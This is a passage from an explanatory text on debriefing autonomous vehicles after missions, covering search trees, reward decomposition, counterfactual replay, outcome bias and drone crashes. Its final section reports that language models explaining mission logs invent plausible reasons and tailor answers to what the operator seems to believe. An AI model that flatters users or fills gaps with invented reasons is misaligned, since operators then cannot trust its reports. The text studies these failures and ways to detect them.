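So far, the engineer has had to work out afterwards what each action would have led to. Some agents predict this before they act, and the log can store their predictions. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, describe one such agent, which plays a custom game in StarCraft II. They built it for studies of AAR/AI, an adaptation of the after-action review in which a person assesses an AI agent.

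Two players buy buildings that produce soldiers in two separate lanes, and try to destroy one of the opponent's two bases. They choose what to buy at up to 40 decision points. At each one, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks every action it can afford and keeps the best 20.
2. It ranks the opponent's possible replies and keeps 10.
3. It predicts the state of the game at the next decision point for each combination of action and reply.
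4. It repeats the process from each predicted state, with fewer actions, to look one decision point further ahead.
5. It scores the final states, which are the leaves of the resulting tree.
6. It passes the scores back up the tree to choose an action.

The last step assumes that the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the agent:

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_b V(s'_{a,b})$$

Here $b$ is the opponent's reply and $s'_{a,b}$ is the predicted next state. If an action gives an 80% chance of winning against one reply and 50% against another, the action's value is 50%. For a drone planning around the weather, averaging over likely conditions would make more sense, because the weather is not an opponent.

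The tree is the calculation that selected the action, whereas a simulator replay shows what an engineer's model predicts. Unlike replay, the tree also contains the agent's own predictions, which a reviewer can check. If the agent predicted an attack in the bottom lane and the attack came in the top lane, the recording shows the mistake. Similarly, if an underwater vehicle that planned this way predicted 40% charge at the end of a leg but arrived with 25%, the operator would know to question its model of the current or the battery.

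The tree also helps operators tell whether the agent discarded a good action in the ranking, predicted the wrong next state, or scored a correctly predicted state badly. They can spot some errors without waiting for the outcome. The StarCraft agent sometimes predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules do not allow, and once predicted two soldiers from a building that could have produced only one. The researchers exaggerated many of these errors to make them visible to participants, so errors in a real vehicle's tree may be harder to spot.

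The recording can confirm predictions only for the action the agent took, and only if the agent had considered the opponent's actual reply. The scores come from a neural network, so a reviewer who asks why a leaf got 60% still has to explain a neural network's output. The tree also covers only two decision points, although some reviewers thought they saw a long-term plan in it. Finally, this learned agent played a game rather than controlling a vehicle, and a vehicle would need to save its tree at every decision so that reviewers could use it in a debrief.

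In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) show what reviewers lose when an agent doesn't plan. For one group of participants, they hid everything in the tree below the first row of actions, which left a value for each action but no predicted states to compare with the recording.

### Splitting the reward

Reward decomposition gets more information out of those values. The designer divides the reward into types before training, and the agent learns a separate action-value for each type $c$. The parts add up to the usual value:

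$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a) \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The survey drone's reward of 10 for returning with photographs could be 1 for getting home and 9 for the photographs. In a strong wind, with an 85% chance of success if it continues, its values would split like this:

| Type of reward | Continue | Turn back |
|---|---|---|
| Getting home | 0.85 | 1 |
| Photographs | 7.65 | 0 |
| Crash | −15 | 0 |
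| Total | −6.5 | 1 |

The parts show that turning back had the better total because the expected loss from a crash outweighed the value of the photographs. An operator who thinks the photographs were worth more risk can now raise that specific point with the developer.

A single neural network can learn all the parts by sharing most of its layers and having a separate output for each type of reward. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that an agent built this way learned about as well as an ordinary one in the simulated motorway. The StarCraft agent also used the method. It divided its predicted chance of winning by which base would fall or end up weakest, so reviewers could see how it predicted it would win.

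If a vehicle's existing policy has only a single value per action, an engineer can run it in a simulator and total each type of reward separately. This produces a similar table, but the numbers describe the simulated outcomes, not the values the policy compared to select an action.

Reward decomposition doesn't identify which input produced a value, so a crash value of −15 could reflect the wind, the battery or something irrelevant. The engineer can find out by altering each input and checking whether the crash value changes. The values are also the policy's own estimates, so, like the importance score, they leave out any danger the policy doesn't detect. This may be why combining bars and videos worked best in Amitai and colleagues' studies, since the videos showed what happened next alongside the policy's predictions in the bars.

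### Where replay goes wrong

A simulator may not behave like the real air or sea. Choi, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *RVPLAYER*, note that investigators would ideally recreate an accident in the field and vary the conditions, but that this is extremely expensive and often impossible. Their system, RVPlayer, instead replays accidents involving robotic vehicles. According to Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), it isolates the combined environmental disturbance during logging and applies it to the drone in the replay. This should make replays of the actual flight more realistic, but the drone recorded disturbances only where it flew, so if it turned back before a ridge, the log contains nothing about the turbulence on the other side.

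Before relying on an outcome effect, the engineer should check that the simulator can reproduce the track the vehicle followed. If it can't, it is unlikely to predict a different track correctly. Rebuilding the scenario also takes work, which *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) avoids by diagnosing faults in heavy-vehicle software from the incident recording alone. That could be a good way to choose which hypotheses to test by replay. The choice effect takes less work to measure, because it usually requires only the policy and the log.

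Saulières describes an early method of measuring the choice effect that tests each feature separately while leaving the others fixed. As with Shapley values, this can create states that could never occur. Suppose a policy receives the battery's voltage, its temperature and the estimated remaining range. If the battery is nearly empty, raising only the voltage gives a healthy voltage with almost no remaining range. Changing all three together gives a realistic state, but the engineer learns only that the battery mattered, not which reading did.

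Changing inputs one at a time can also hide a cause. If the cold battery and the headwind were each enough to make the drone turn back, removing either would leave the decision unchanged, and both would appear irrelevant. The engineer has to remove them together, then restore each one separately to see whether the drone turns back.

*AutonomyLens* (2026), a design for testing autonomous systems in simulation, gives the example of a search drone that loses sight of a missing person near dense trees when wind gusts coincide with poor satellite positioning. The proposed follow-up tests include stronger gusts and earlier loss of positioning. These would show how the drone copes with worse conditions, but separating the two causes would require one run with gusts and good positioning and another with poor positioning in still air.

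A policy's internal memory causes a different problem. If the policy has received low voltage readings for ten minutes, its memory may still reflect them after the engineer corrects the latest one, so the decision may not change even though voltage was the reason for it. Singh and colleagues' robot has this kind of memory, since its state combines an encoding of the current image with an encoding of its history. The engineer could correct the voltage from the start of the ten minutes and let the memory update, but the policy might then have made different choices along the way and never reached the place where it turned back. One compromise is to keep the recorded route and other inputs fixed while the memory updates, and to say in the debrief that they were artificially held fixed.

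Even when every replay is valid, there are too many possible changes to report. A policy with 20 inputs has 190 pairs of inputs, and each input can change by any amount. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares methods for finding a change that would have avoided a failure. It measures how often each method finds one, how close the changed case is to the original, and how long the search takes, with limits of 100 to 400 simulation runs. Which change is closest depends on the units, so someone has to decide whether half a volt is a bigger change than two metres per second of wind.

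A change can also be close to the original and still not be useful. Saulières describes a method that requires features to be actionable, meaning the user knows how to raise or lower them. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for changes to the agent's actions that would have led to a better outcome. It draws on earlier work that limits how many actions may differ from the original sequence. This approach is more useful to a developer who wants to improve the policy than to an operator who can't alter it.

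In a debrief, it makes sense to start with the operator's question and the conditions the operator can control. Reviewers should write down which changes they will test before running any of them, and report all the results, including changes that made no difference. Otherwise, after a few hundred replays, they will probably find at least one change that supports the explanation they already preferred.

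## Explaining a success, a failure and a turnaround

Counterfactual replay can test an explanation, but reviewers first have to decide what needs explaining, which depends on how the mission ended. After a crash, everyone asks what went wrong, but a success may prompt no questions. The track on the map doesn't show whether a turnaround was a good decision or a wasted trip.

### What the vehicle was meant to do

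Whatever the outcome, reviewers have to compare what the vehicle did with what its operator or commander intended, which can differ from the literal orders. Armies call this intention the commander's intent. *Meaningful Human Command* quotes an Australian definition of it as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". When a subordinate solves problems independently within that intent, the doctrine calls it disciplined initiative.

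The paper illustrates this with a fictional mission in which an uncrewed ground vehicle must carry an unconscious soldier from a battle to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5% to the travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation. On the way, a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but it is in a communications dead zone and the message doesn't get through at first, so it takes the detour without a reply. The commander receives the message when the vehicle is partway round and approves the detour, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

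The commander accepts that the vehicle's detour exceeded its 5% limit in service of the mission. The intent was to save the soldier's life, stay hidden and avoid delay, and waiting at the tree for a radio link would have served none of these well. A reviewer who considered only the limit would probably call the detour a breach of orders.

The review should go further, because the order doesn't cover what to do if the notification fails, and asking for a recommendation suggests that the commander expected to make the decision. The vehicle had already slowed down to raise less dust, which added 2–3% to the journey. If the 7% was on top of this, the total delay was close to 10%. Reviewers would want to establish that figure and find out whether the vehicle could have regained the link by driving back a short way. They should also make sure that the next order covers a loss of contact.

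A learned policy adds a complication because it is optimized for the rewards used in training, which may not match the intent of a particular mission. The drone that flies home and leaves a person in the water may be doing exactly what it was rewarded for in training.

### Judging a decision by its result

The commander in the story approved the detour before knowing how it would end. If the vehicle had then run into an enemy patrol, the decision would have been the same, but reviewers would probably have judged it more harshly. This is outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision more highly when it turns out well, even if the result adds nothing relevant to what the judge already knows.

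Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including the odds the decision-maker had faced. The students rated each decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average, they rated the same decision 0.70 higher when it ended well than when it ended badly. The true effect may be larger, because each student rated both versions and many remembered their earlier answer.

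*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated one part of the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. In the scenario, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The decision to operate scored 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Even the roughly 40 participants who said that the outcome should not count gave average scores of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

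The gap was wider when a physician made the decision (1.36 points) than when the patient did (0.86). A vehicle also decides on someone else's behalf, so reviewers may be especially prone to the bias when judging its decisions. This is a guess, because the experiments used short written cases about human decisions and involved no vehicles or operators.

Outcomes can sometimes be fair evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that if a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that warning signs were present. In a debrief with a complete log, reviewers can see what information reached the policy, so they don't need to infer it from the result. The result can still improve their estimate of the odds on similar missions.

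Telling people about the bias may not be enough, because even participants who rejected judging decisions by their outcomes still showed it. Aiyer and colleagues cite research by Sezer and others in which people showed less bias if they had to consider the decision-maker's intentions first. A debrief could do something similar by giving one reviewer the log only up to the decision point. That reviewer would then write down what the vehicle should have done, and why, before learning how the mission ended.

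### After a failure

Reviewers should start at launch and work forwards until they find the first departure from intent. Suppose a gust blows a drone into a tree at minute 14. A reviewer who works backwards from the crash reaches the gust first and may stop there. Working forwards, the reviewer would find that at minute 9 the drone descended from its planned 40 metres, where the gust would not have blown it into a tree, to 15 metres, which put it among the trees.

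The next step is to find out what kind of error it was. Gu, Siu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* that military debriefs typically attribute an error to perception, decision-making or execution. If the vehicle has a good log, each of these can be tested for separately.

| Type of error | What to compare | How it could explain the descent |
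|---|---|---|
| Perception | The policy's inputs with an independent record | The altimeter read 65 metres when the drone was at 40, so the policy descended by 25 |
| Decision | The chosen action with the alternatives, given the same inputs | The altimeter was right, but the policy chose to fly at 15 metres |
| Execution | The action the policy chose with what the vehicle did | The policy chose 40 metres, but a failing motor could not hold the height |

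It makes sense to check perception first, because a false input can make a good decision look absurd. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones cut power to their propellers in mid-air during tests in Oregon, one at 217 feet and the other, four minutes later, at 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, faulty readings from the lidar (a laser sensor that measures height) indicated that the drones had landed. Drones should cut power after landing, so the error was in perception.

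Reviewers also need to know why the reading was wrong. Bloomberg's report, drawing on documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), blamed a software update that had made the sensors more easily confused by rain. But the NTSB's final report found that there had been no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record for one of the crashes, lists the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. An operator who believed the rain explanation might have grounded the drones only on wet days and left the fault unfixed.

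A perception error also raises the question of why nothing contradicted the false reading. The previous model had two switches underneath that closed on contact with the ground, and its software required two of three sensors to agree that it had landed. Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that a backup sensor of this kind might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the report misleading and said it had found other ways to perform the switches' function. These were real aircraft, but they probably used a conventional rule, not a learned policy, to shut down the propellers after landing.

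The three categories leave out errors in the plan itself. In October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other. FLYING reports that the first drone's last broadcast altitude was about 200 feet, the planned altitude, and that the crane's boom could reach about 300 feet. The first drone's altitude data therefore shows no departure from the plan. The second drone descended from about 200 feet to 60 before it lost contact, but it is unclear whether it descended before or after it hit the crane. If the drones were supposed to detect cranes, reviewers should look for an error in perception or decision-making. If they weren't, the error was in the plan, because the route passed through an obstacle.

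Perception and decision-making are also hard to separate in a policy that maps camera images directly to actions, because the log has no intermediate entry such as "tree ahead". An engineer can replay the decision after making the tree stand out more in the image. If the policy then avoids the tree, the original problem was probably perception. If the policy still flies into it, the test is less conclusive, because the network may not recognise trees at all.

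If the error seems to be in a decision, reviewers still have to work out whether the decision was bad or just unlucky. For the invented survey drone in a light wind, continuing is the right choice under the designer's rewards even though one in 20 such flights ends in a crash, so a crash doesn't make the decision wrong. An operator who finds a 5% risk of losing the drone unacceptable has good reason to object to the rewards rather than the decision. Retraining the policy with the same rewards would probably produce the same choice.

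The estimated risk of 5% could also be wrong, and the operator can use flight outcomes to check it. One crash in ten light-wind flights would be unsurprising if the real risk is 5%. Three or more would happen only about 1% of the time, so the operator should then stop attributing the crashes to luck and ask the developer where the estimate came from.

### After a success

After a success, people seldom ask whether the vehicle succeeded for the reason its operator assumes, or how close it came to failing.

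The best evidence that reviewing successes is worthwhile comes from *After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005), which studied soldiers in two companies of an elite Israeli unit on a navigation course. Each soldier memorised a route and then walked it alone, trying to reach set points quickly without looking at a map. After each exercise, a commander spent about 15 minutes reviewing it with the soldier. Commanders in one company discussed only what had gone wrong, as was usual in the unit, while those in the other also asked which decisions had led to the successes. The table gives the average scores for the three exercises that followed the first of these new reviews.

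| Exercise | Reviewed failures only | Reviewed failures and successes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 54.4 | 46.4 |
| Second | 65.7 | 63.9 |
| Third | 71.3 | 76.4 |

The company that reviewed both successes and failures improved by 30 points and the other by 17, even though the exercises got harder. Interviews with ten soldiers from each company suggest why. Before the change, soldiers in both companies gave about seven causes for a failure but only four for a success. After a week, the soldiers who reviewed successes gave 7.3 causes for a success, while the other company's figure stayed at 4.

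The result is promising but not very strong. The difference in improvement was at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), with scores available for 76 of the 98 soldiers. The army did not let the researchers assign soldiers individually, and the company that improved more had started lower, so it had more room to improve. But it also finished higher, which catching up alone wouldn't explain. The soldiers were also reviewing their own decisions and could decide differently the next day. An operator who reviews a vehicle's success may learn to predict the vehicle better, but the review doesn't change the vehicle's policy.

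To check whether the vehicle succeeded for the intended reason, reviewers should state that reason before testing it by replay. Suppose a ground robot delivers supplies along the right track through a wood, and its operator assumes that it recognised the track. The engineer edits the tyre marks out of the camera images and replays the junctions. If the robot now picks the wrong branch, it was following the marks left by the last vehicle, which the record of successful deliveries would not have shown. The next delivery could then fail if heavy rain washes the marks away.

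Reviewers can see how close the vehicle came to failing by checking its margins, such as the charge left on landing or the shortest distance to an obstacle. If a drone has to land with at least 20% battery and its last five flights ended with 34%, 31%, 27%, 24% and 22%, all five succeeded, but the sixth will probably end below the limit. For a close call that depended on luck, the engineer can simulate that part of the mission repeatedly and count the crashes.

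*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations find it harder to learn from a near miss, where chance helped to avert a failure, than from an obvious failure. A later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), adds that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimate the danger next time and make riskier decisions. An operator whose drone clears a power line by half a metre could easily become more confident.

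BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of in-flight anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was more likely to recognise near misses, rather than treat them as successes, when its leaders stressed safety and the project's importance. Physical inspection can also reveal damage from a successful mission. *Modeling risk perception for mars rover supervisory control* compares how people operated NASA's Mars Science Laboratory rover before and after they discovered damage to its wheels. How far the rover drove and how often they used its autonomous driving were among the factors that changed with their perception of risk.

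A run of successes is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true failure rate is $p$ and missions are independent, the chance of 20 missions without a failure is $(1-p)^{20}$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

A vehicle with 20 successes and no failures could therefore fail on about one mission in seven. It would take 59 missions without a failure to bring the upper limit on its failure rate below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. Few operators will fly 299 missions before they have to decide how closely to supervise the vehicle, which is a good reason to study margins as well as count failures.

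The calculation is also valid only if every mission was equally risky and used the same policy. If only two of the 20 flights took place in strong wind, the limit for strong wind is 78%, so the record provides almost no evidence about flights in those conditions.

### After a turnaround

Turnarounds are the hardest outcome to learn from without replay because the operator never sees what would have happened if the vehicle had continued. An unnecessary turnaround and one that saved the vehicle both end with an intact vehicle and an unfinished job. Reviewers need to find out what made the vehicle turn back, what information the decision relied on, whether that information was true, and what would probably have happened otherwise.

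The cause may be a fixed failsafe rather than the learned policy. Amazon's MK30, for example, has a "safe contingent landing" for unexpected weather, obstacles, air traffic or multiple system failures. According to FLYING, the drone switches to vertical flight, scans the ground for a clear spot and lands. Similarly, a low battery or a lost radio link can trigger a failsafe that returns a vehicle to base.

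If the log records both the action the policy chose and the action the vehicle carried out, reviewers can easily tell whether the policy or an override made the vehicle turn back. When the policy chose "continue" and the vehicle turned back, something overrode the policy, and reviewers should look for a failsafe trigger or an operator command. When the policy chose "turn back" and no failsafe was active, the decision was the policy's. A policy's decisions can also lead to an override. If a policy flies a drone so fast that the battery drops to the failsafe's limit halfway through the mission, the failsafe turns the drone back because the policy's earlier decisions drained the battery.

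A debrief should also check a failsafe's response as well as its trigger, because a failsafe can be triggered correctly and still lead to an accident. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) covers a flight in which Amazon set out to test the MK30 drone's contingent landing. Staff placed a cart in the delivery area, and an employee deliberately flew another drone above the MK30 while it hovered. The flight ended in a collision that substantially damaged the MK30.

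If the policy was responsible, reviewers should identify the values in its inputs and memory that affected the choice and compare them with an independent record. They should then judge the choice twice, first given the vehicle's information and then given the true conditions. The appropriate response depends on whether the information was true and whether the choice made sense given that information.

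| | The information was true | The information was false |
|---|---|---|
| Turning back made sense given the information | Keep the policy, and plan the next mission differently | Repair the sensor or estimator |
| Turning back made no sense given the information | Report the policy to the developer, and avoid those conditions for now | Repair the sensor, and report the policy as well |

### A survey boat turns back

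In this invented example, an uncrewed boat with a learned policy finishes eight of its ten survey lines, then turns for home with 38% battery. The operator had expected it to finish all ten and wants to know whether to send it out again the next morning.

The boat's failsafe triggers at 20% battery, so it was not active. Nobody had sent a command, and the log shows that the policy initiated the return. Its inputs included the battery charge, the distance home (9 kilometres) and an estimate of the current. The first two were correct, but the boat's current meter reported a current of 1.0 metres per second against the boat on the way home, while a moored buoy near the site measured 0.2 at the same time. The boat also got home much faster than the higher figure would have allowed, although that alone would be weak evidence because the tide might have turned.

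The policy chooses partly by chance, so the engineer replays the decision 100 times with the logged estimate. The policy turns back 91 times. The engineer then substitutes the buoy's figure, both at the decision and in the earlier readings that could have affected the policy's memory. In another 100 replays, the policy turns back 12 times. A drop of 79 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, so the false estimate was the main reason for the turnaround.

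The replays do not show whether turning back was sensible, so the reviewers work out how much battery the boat would have needed. It travels at 2 metres per second through the water and uses 12% of its battery per hour. The last two lines would have taken an hour and left the boat the same distance from home. The operator wants it to return with at least 5% of its battery left.

| | Logged current, 1.0 m/s | Corrected current, 0.2 m/s |
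|---|---|---|
| Speed over the ground on the way home | 1.0 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| Time to get home | 2.5 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Battery needed to get home | 30% | 17% |
| Battery left if it turns back at once | 8% | 21% |
| Battery left if it finishes the survey first | None: it runs out on the way | 9% |
| Turnarounds in 100 replays | 91 | 12 |

If the logged current had been real, a boat that stayed to finish would have needed 42% and run out of power before it got home, so turning back was the right choice given that information. With the real current, it could have finished and come home with 9% left. To allow for changes in wind and tide, the engineer also simulates finishing the survey 100 times from the true conditions, and the boat gets home with at least 5% left in 94 runs.

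A sensing fault therefore drove a decision that was reasonable on its inputs. The debrief needs only three sentences:

> The boat turned back with 38% battery because its current meter showed a 1.0 m/s current against it on the way home, too strong for it to finish the survey and return. The real current was about 0.2 m/s, so the boat could probably have finished and come home with about 9%. The current meter should be repaired and checked before the next launch, and the policy should not be retrained because of this turnaround.

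The last instruction matters because the obvious response to an overcautious boat is to train it to accept more risk. If the developers took the mission at face value and trained the policy to continue with 38% battery and a current of 1.0 metres per second, the boat would finish its survey when the meter was wrong, but would run out of power on the way home if the reading was accurate.

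## Putting the explanation into words with language models

Someone had to write the survey boat's three-sentence debrief from log entries, replay results and a battery calculation. Software can also do this. The older method fills in sentence templates, while the newer one gives the mission record to a language model, a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Language models write better than templates and can answer questions, but they may also state reasons that nobody has established.

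### Templates

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "The boat turned back at [time] with [charge]% battery because [cause]." Software fills each gap from the log or the output of an explanation method. More elaborate systems use grammar rules to build sentences from stored facts. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) describes early robots that used predefined structures such as syntax trees, and others that generated answers to common debugging questions.

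With a template, the same data always produce the same sentence, and the software can't add a number or a cause that the data don't contain. A developer can also check the wording of every template before the first mission. But if a surrogate tree gives the wrong cause, the template will state it just as clearly as a correct one.

Templates also can't answer questions that nobody anticipated. An operator who asks whether the boat turned back earlier than it did last week will get no answer unless a developer has written a template for comparing missions. And text assembled by rules becomes hard to read as the number of facts grows. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one plan "is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than" another. At the highest level of detail,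 the paper's rule-based comparisons of two robot runs averaged 1,789 words, which would take about 12 minutes to read aloud.

### Giving the record to a language model

*When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025) lists uses of language models in drone software, including status summaries, reports and chatbots that answer questions about missions. In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues trained language models to give operators updates during a mission. In a debrief, the software would send the model a prompt containing instructions, a description of the vehicle and its mission, log entries, and the operator's question.

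The prompt is usually the language model's only source of information about the vehicle. If the prompt gives the wind speed and battery voltage when a drone turned back, the model can repeat those values and suggest which one mattered. It can't check this by running the drone's policy unless the software lets it.

Mission logs may also be too long for one prompt. If each of the 1,350 decisions in a 22.5-minute mission takes 200 tokens (words or parts of words), the log is 270,000 tokens long. One solution is retrieval, in which the software searches the log for entries related to the question and sends the model only those. But the search can easily miss the cause of a decision. For example, the question "Why did the drone turn back?" resembles the entry for the turn, but not the battery readings from the previous ten minutes that explain it.

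### The after-action explanation tool

The system closest to a complete debrief is the after-action explanation tool from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. Gu and colleagues built it for teams of one person and one AI agent in the video game Minecraft. The team has 15 minutes to build a house to a set plan, and then the person reviews the mission in a web page with four parts:

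- **Video replay.** Two videos show the mission from the person's and the agent's points of view. They share one timeline, with markers at the agent's decision points.
- **Mission context document.** This text file, written before the mission, describes its purpose and phases, what each team member can do, and how the agent makes decisions. It can also include technical papers about the agent and instructions on how the chat should answer.
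- **Mission timeline.** This file lists events in order, each with a time and details such as the agent's position, inventory and current action.
- **Chat.** The person types questions, and the language model GPT-4 answers them.

With each question, the software sends GPT-4 the context document, the timeline and the conversation so far. It doesn't send the video, but it includes the time at which the person paused the replay, so GPT-4 can match a question like "What is it doing now?" to the right events.

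In the researchers' example, the agent keeps chopping wood after the person already has enough for the whole house. The person notices this in the replay and asks which phase of its decision tree the agent was in. The answer helps the person work with the agent in the next round.

GPT-4 can answer that question because the agent follows a readable decision tree, and the log records the active phase and branch at each event. The tool's other agent uses a language model to turn the player's instructions into ready-made skills. Neither agent uses an opaque policy trained by reinforcement learning. If a vehicle did, the timeline could list the inputs and the chosen action but not the reason for it, so an engineer would have to add replay results or a path through a surrogate tree.

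The model would also lack the video, so if an operator pointed to a power line on the screen and asked why the drone flew so close to it, the model couldn't tell from the time alone what the operator was seeing. To make the file easier to analyse, the timeline also records events rather than regular samples, so like other event logs it can omit a failure to react.

Gu and colleagues proposed a user study but reported no results, so there is no evidence yet that the tool improves anyone's understanding. Participants would build a house three times, with or without the tool between rounds. The researchers could introduce errors into the agent's perception, decisions or actions and see whether participants could work out why it behaved oddly. This would be a good test because the researchers would know the real cause.

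### How the accounts go wrong

Explanations that language models generate from real robot logs may be inaccurate. In *Explaining Autonomy*, Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024) used retrieval and a language model to explain a robot's behaviour from its log files. Gu and colleagues report that the paper's user study found the explanations clear and understandable but not consistently accurate. In an earlier study, a language model given a robot's logs also had significant problems with accuracy.

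One likely cause is that the model fills gaps in the record with a reason that seems sensible. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, tested this on a simulated rescue team in a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer cleared rubble and a medic treated victims. Some agents dealt with rubble or victims as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first. The researchers asked a language model to explain moves that fitted both strategies. The table shows how often the model identified the right strategy, and each figure is based on 20 explanations.

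| What the prompt said about the agent's behaviour | Agent acts at once | Agent explores first |
|---|---|---|
| The path through a surrogate tree | 90% | 90% |
| Examples of the agent's decisions | 60% | 0% |
| Nothing beyond the current situation | 70% | 0% |

Without the tree, the model usually described the agent as acting at once, which is what most people would expect of a rescuer. Its descriptions were therefore often right for agents that did this and always wrong for those that explored first. A debrief could easily have the same problem. If a drone turned back because the sun was low, a model given only the log will probably attribute the decision to the wind or the battery.

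The tree's path helped the model a great deal but didn't solve the problem completely. Some agents ignored rubble and victims and moved in a fixed pattern. With the path, the model recognised this strategy 80% of the time, but gave the right reason for the agent's next move only 25% of the time.

Readers may not notice invented reasons. Forty people who compared pairs of explanations preferred the model's wording of the tree's path to a template's. They also compared the model's wording with explanations based on examples of the agent's decisions. Half of these example-based explanations contained something false, but this made no significant difference to people's preferences. In a smaller study, participants often expected the agent to act at once, which the model had also predicted. A reader who shares the model's assumptions has little reason to question its explanation. Current models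 probably invent less than those of 2023, but they still have no access to a reason that is missing from the prompt.

Omissions are even harder to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how people respond to flaws in a language model's written reasoning. When the reasoning left out a step, people failed to notice in nearly 60% of cases. Their average trust was 2.86 out of 7, not far below the 3.23 they gave to reasoning without flaws. The study wasn't about vehicles, but omissions in a debrief can also be hard to notice. "The boat turned back because of a strong current" sounds complete even if it leaves out that the current meter was wrong.

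Time causes problems as well. In the drone trials by Ramos Silva and Burke, the language models had no clock and could let time pass only by making another call to the software. When told to hold position for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 flights. A model that reads a finished log doesn't have to wait, but it still depends on the times in its prompt. If a drone turned back at 11:02:14 and lost its radio link at 11:02:20, the model might wrongly write that the drone turned back because it lost the link. Software can catch this mistake by rejecting any cause that came after the decision.

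The operator's question can also distort the answer, because language models tend to give answers that match what the user seems to believe. An operator who asks "Why did the wind make it turn back?" may get a detailed explanation based on the wind, even if something else caused the turn. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with mission logs. Reviewers can check for it by starting a new conversation and asking why the battery made the vehicle turn back. If one answer attributes the turn to the wind and the other to the battery, neither is reliable.

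### Grounding the text in an ontology

One remedy is to have ordinary software work out the facts and use the language model only to word them. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues did this with an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. In their experiment, a robot arm and a person inspected 12 computer drive cases. The arm left cases for the person when its image recognition had low confidence.

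The researchers recorded 18 runs and calculated three properties of each: the number of inspections, the total time, and how often the robot was uncertain. Rules then compared the runs and labelled a run typical if it fell within the usual range on all three properties, and atypical otherwise. The usual range for each property was the narrowest one that contained at least 68% of the runs, or 13 of the 18.

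Comparing every pair of runs produced 153 rule-based texts at each of three levels of detail. A language model small enough to run on a single graphics card then rewrote the texts, with instructions to shorten and simplify them while keeping their meaning.

| Level of detail | Rule-based text | Rewritten text | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 words | 19 words | 33% |
| Medium | 742 words | 105 words | 86% |
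| High | 1,789 words | 132 words | 93% |

The rewritten texts were clearly more practical, but the evidence that they kept the meaning is weak. The researchers measured similarity by counting the words each pair of texts shared, and got average scores between 0.71 and 0.87 out of 1. By this measure, "Run A was faster than run B" and "Run B was faster than run A" are identical, so a high score can't rule out that the model reversed a comparison. One rewritten text was 941 words long and harder to read than the original. The researchers did not test any of the texts on users.

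This comparison would suit a debrief where the operator wants to know whether a flight was unusual. An ontology's rules could show that a drone used far more battery than on most previous surveys, and the language model could put that into one sentence. The comparison would not explain why a learned policy made the drone turn back, because the rules compare mission results and don't examine the policy.

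### Writing a structured report first

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, use a structured report as an intermediate step between the log and the narrative. They tested this approach on software agents that answer questions with tools such as web search. An execution trace records what such an agent did and what its tools returned.

The software splits the agent's goal into separate requirements. At each step in the trace, a language model makes a provisional judgment about whether the agent's next action treated a requirement as settled, and what evidence the agent had for it. Each positive finding needs a pointer to the trace entry that supports it. Ordinary code discards findings with missing or invalid pointers, then compares what the agent did with the evidence it had. A language model then writes the narrative from the resulting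 report, not from the raw trace.

The table applies the comparison to the invented survey drone and the requirement that it photograph the northern strip of the site.

| What the drone did | Evidence in the log that the photographs exist | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Moved on to the next strip | Yes | The action had support |
| Moved on to the next strip | No | The drone acted without evidence |
| Photographed the strip again | Yes | The drone missed the evidence |
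| Photographed the strip again | No | The requirement was still open |

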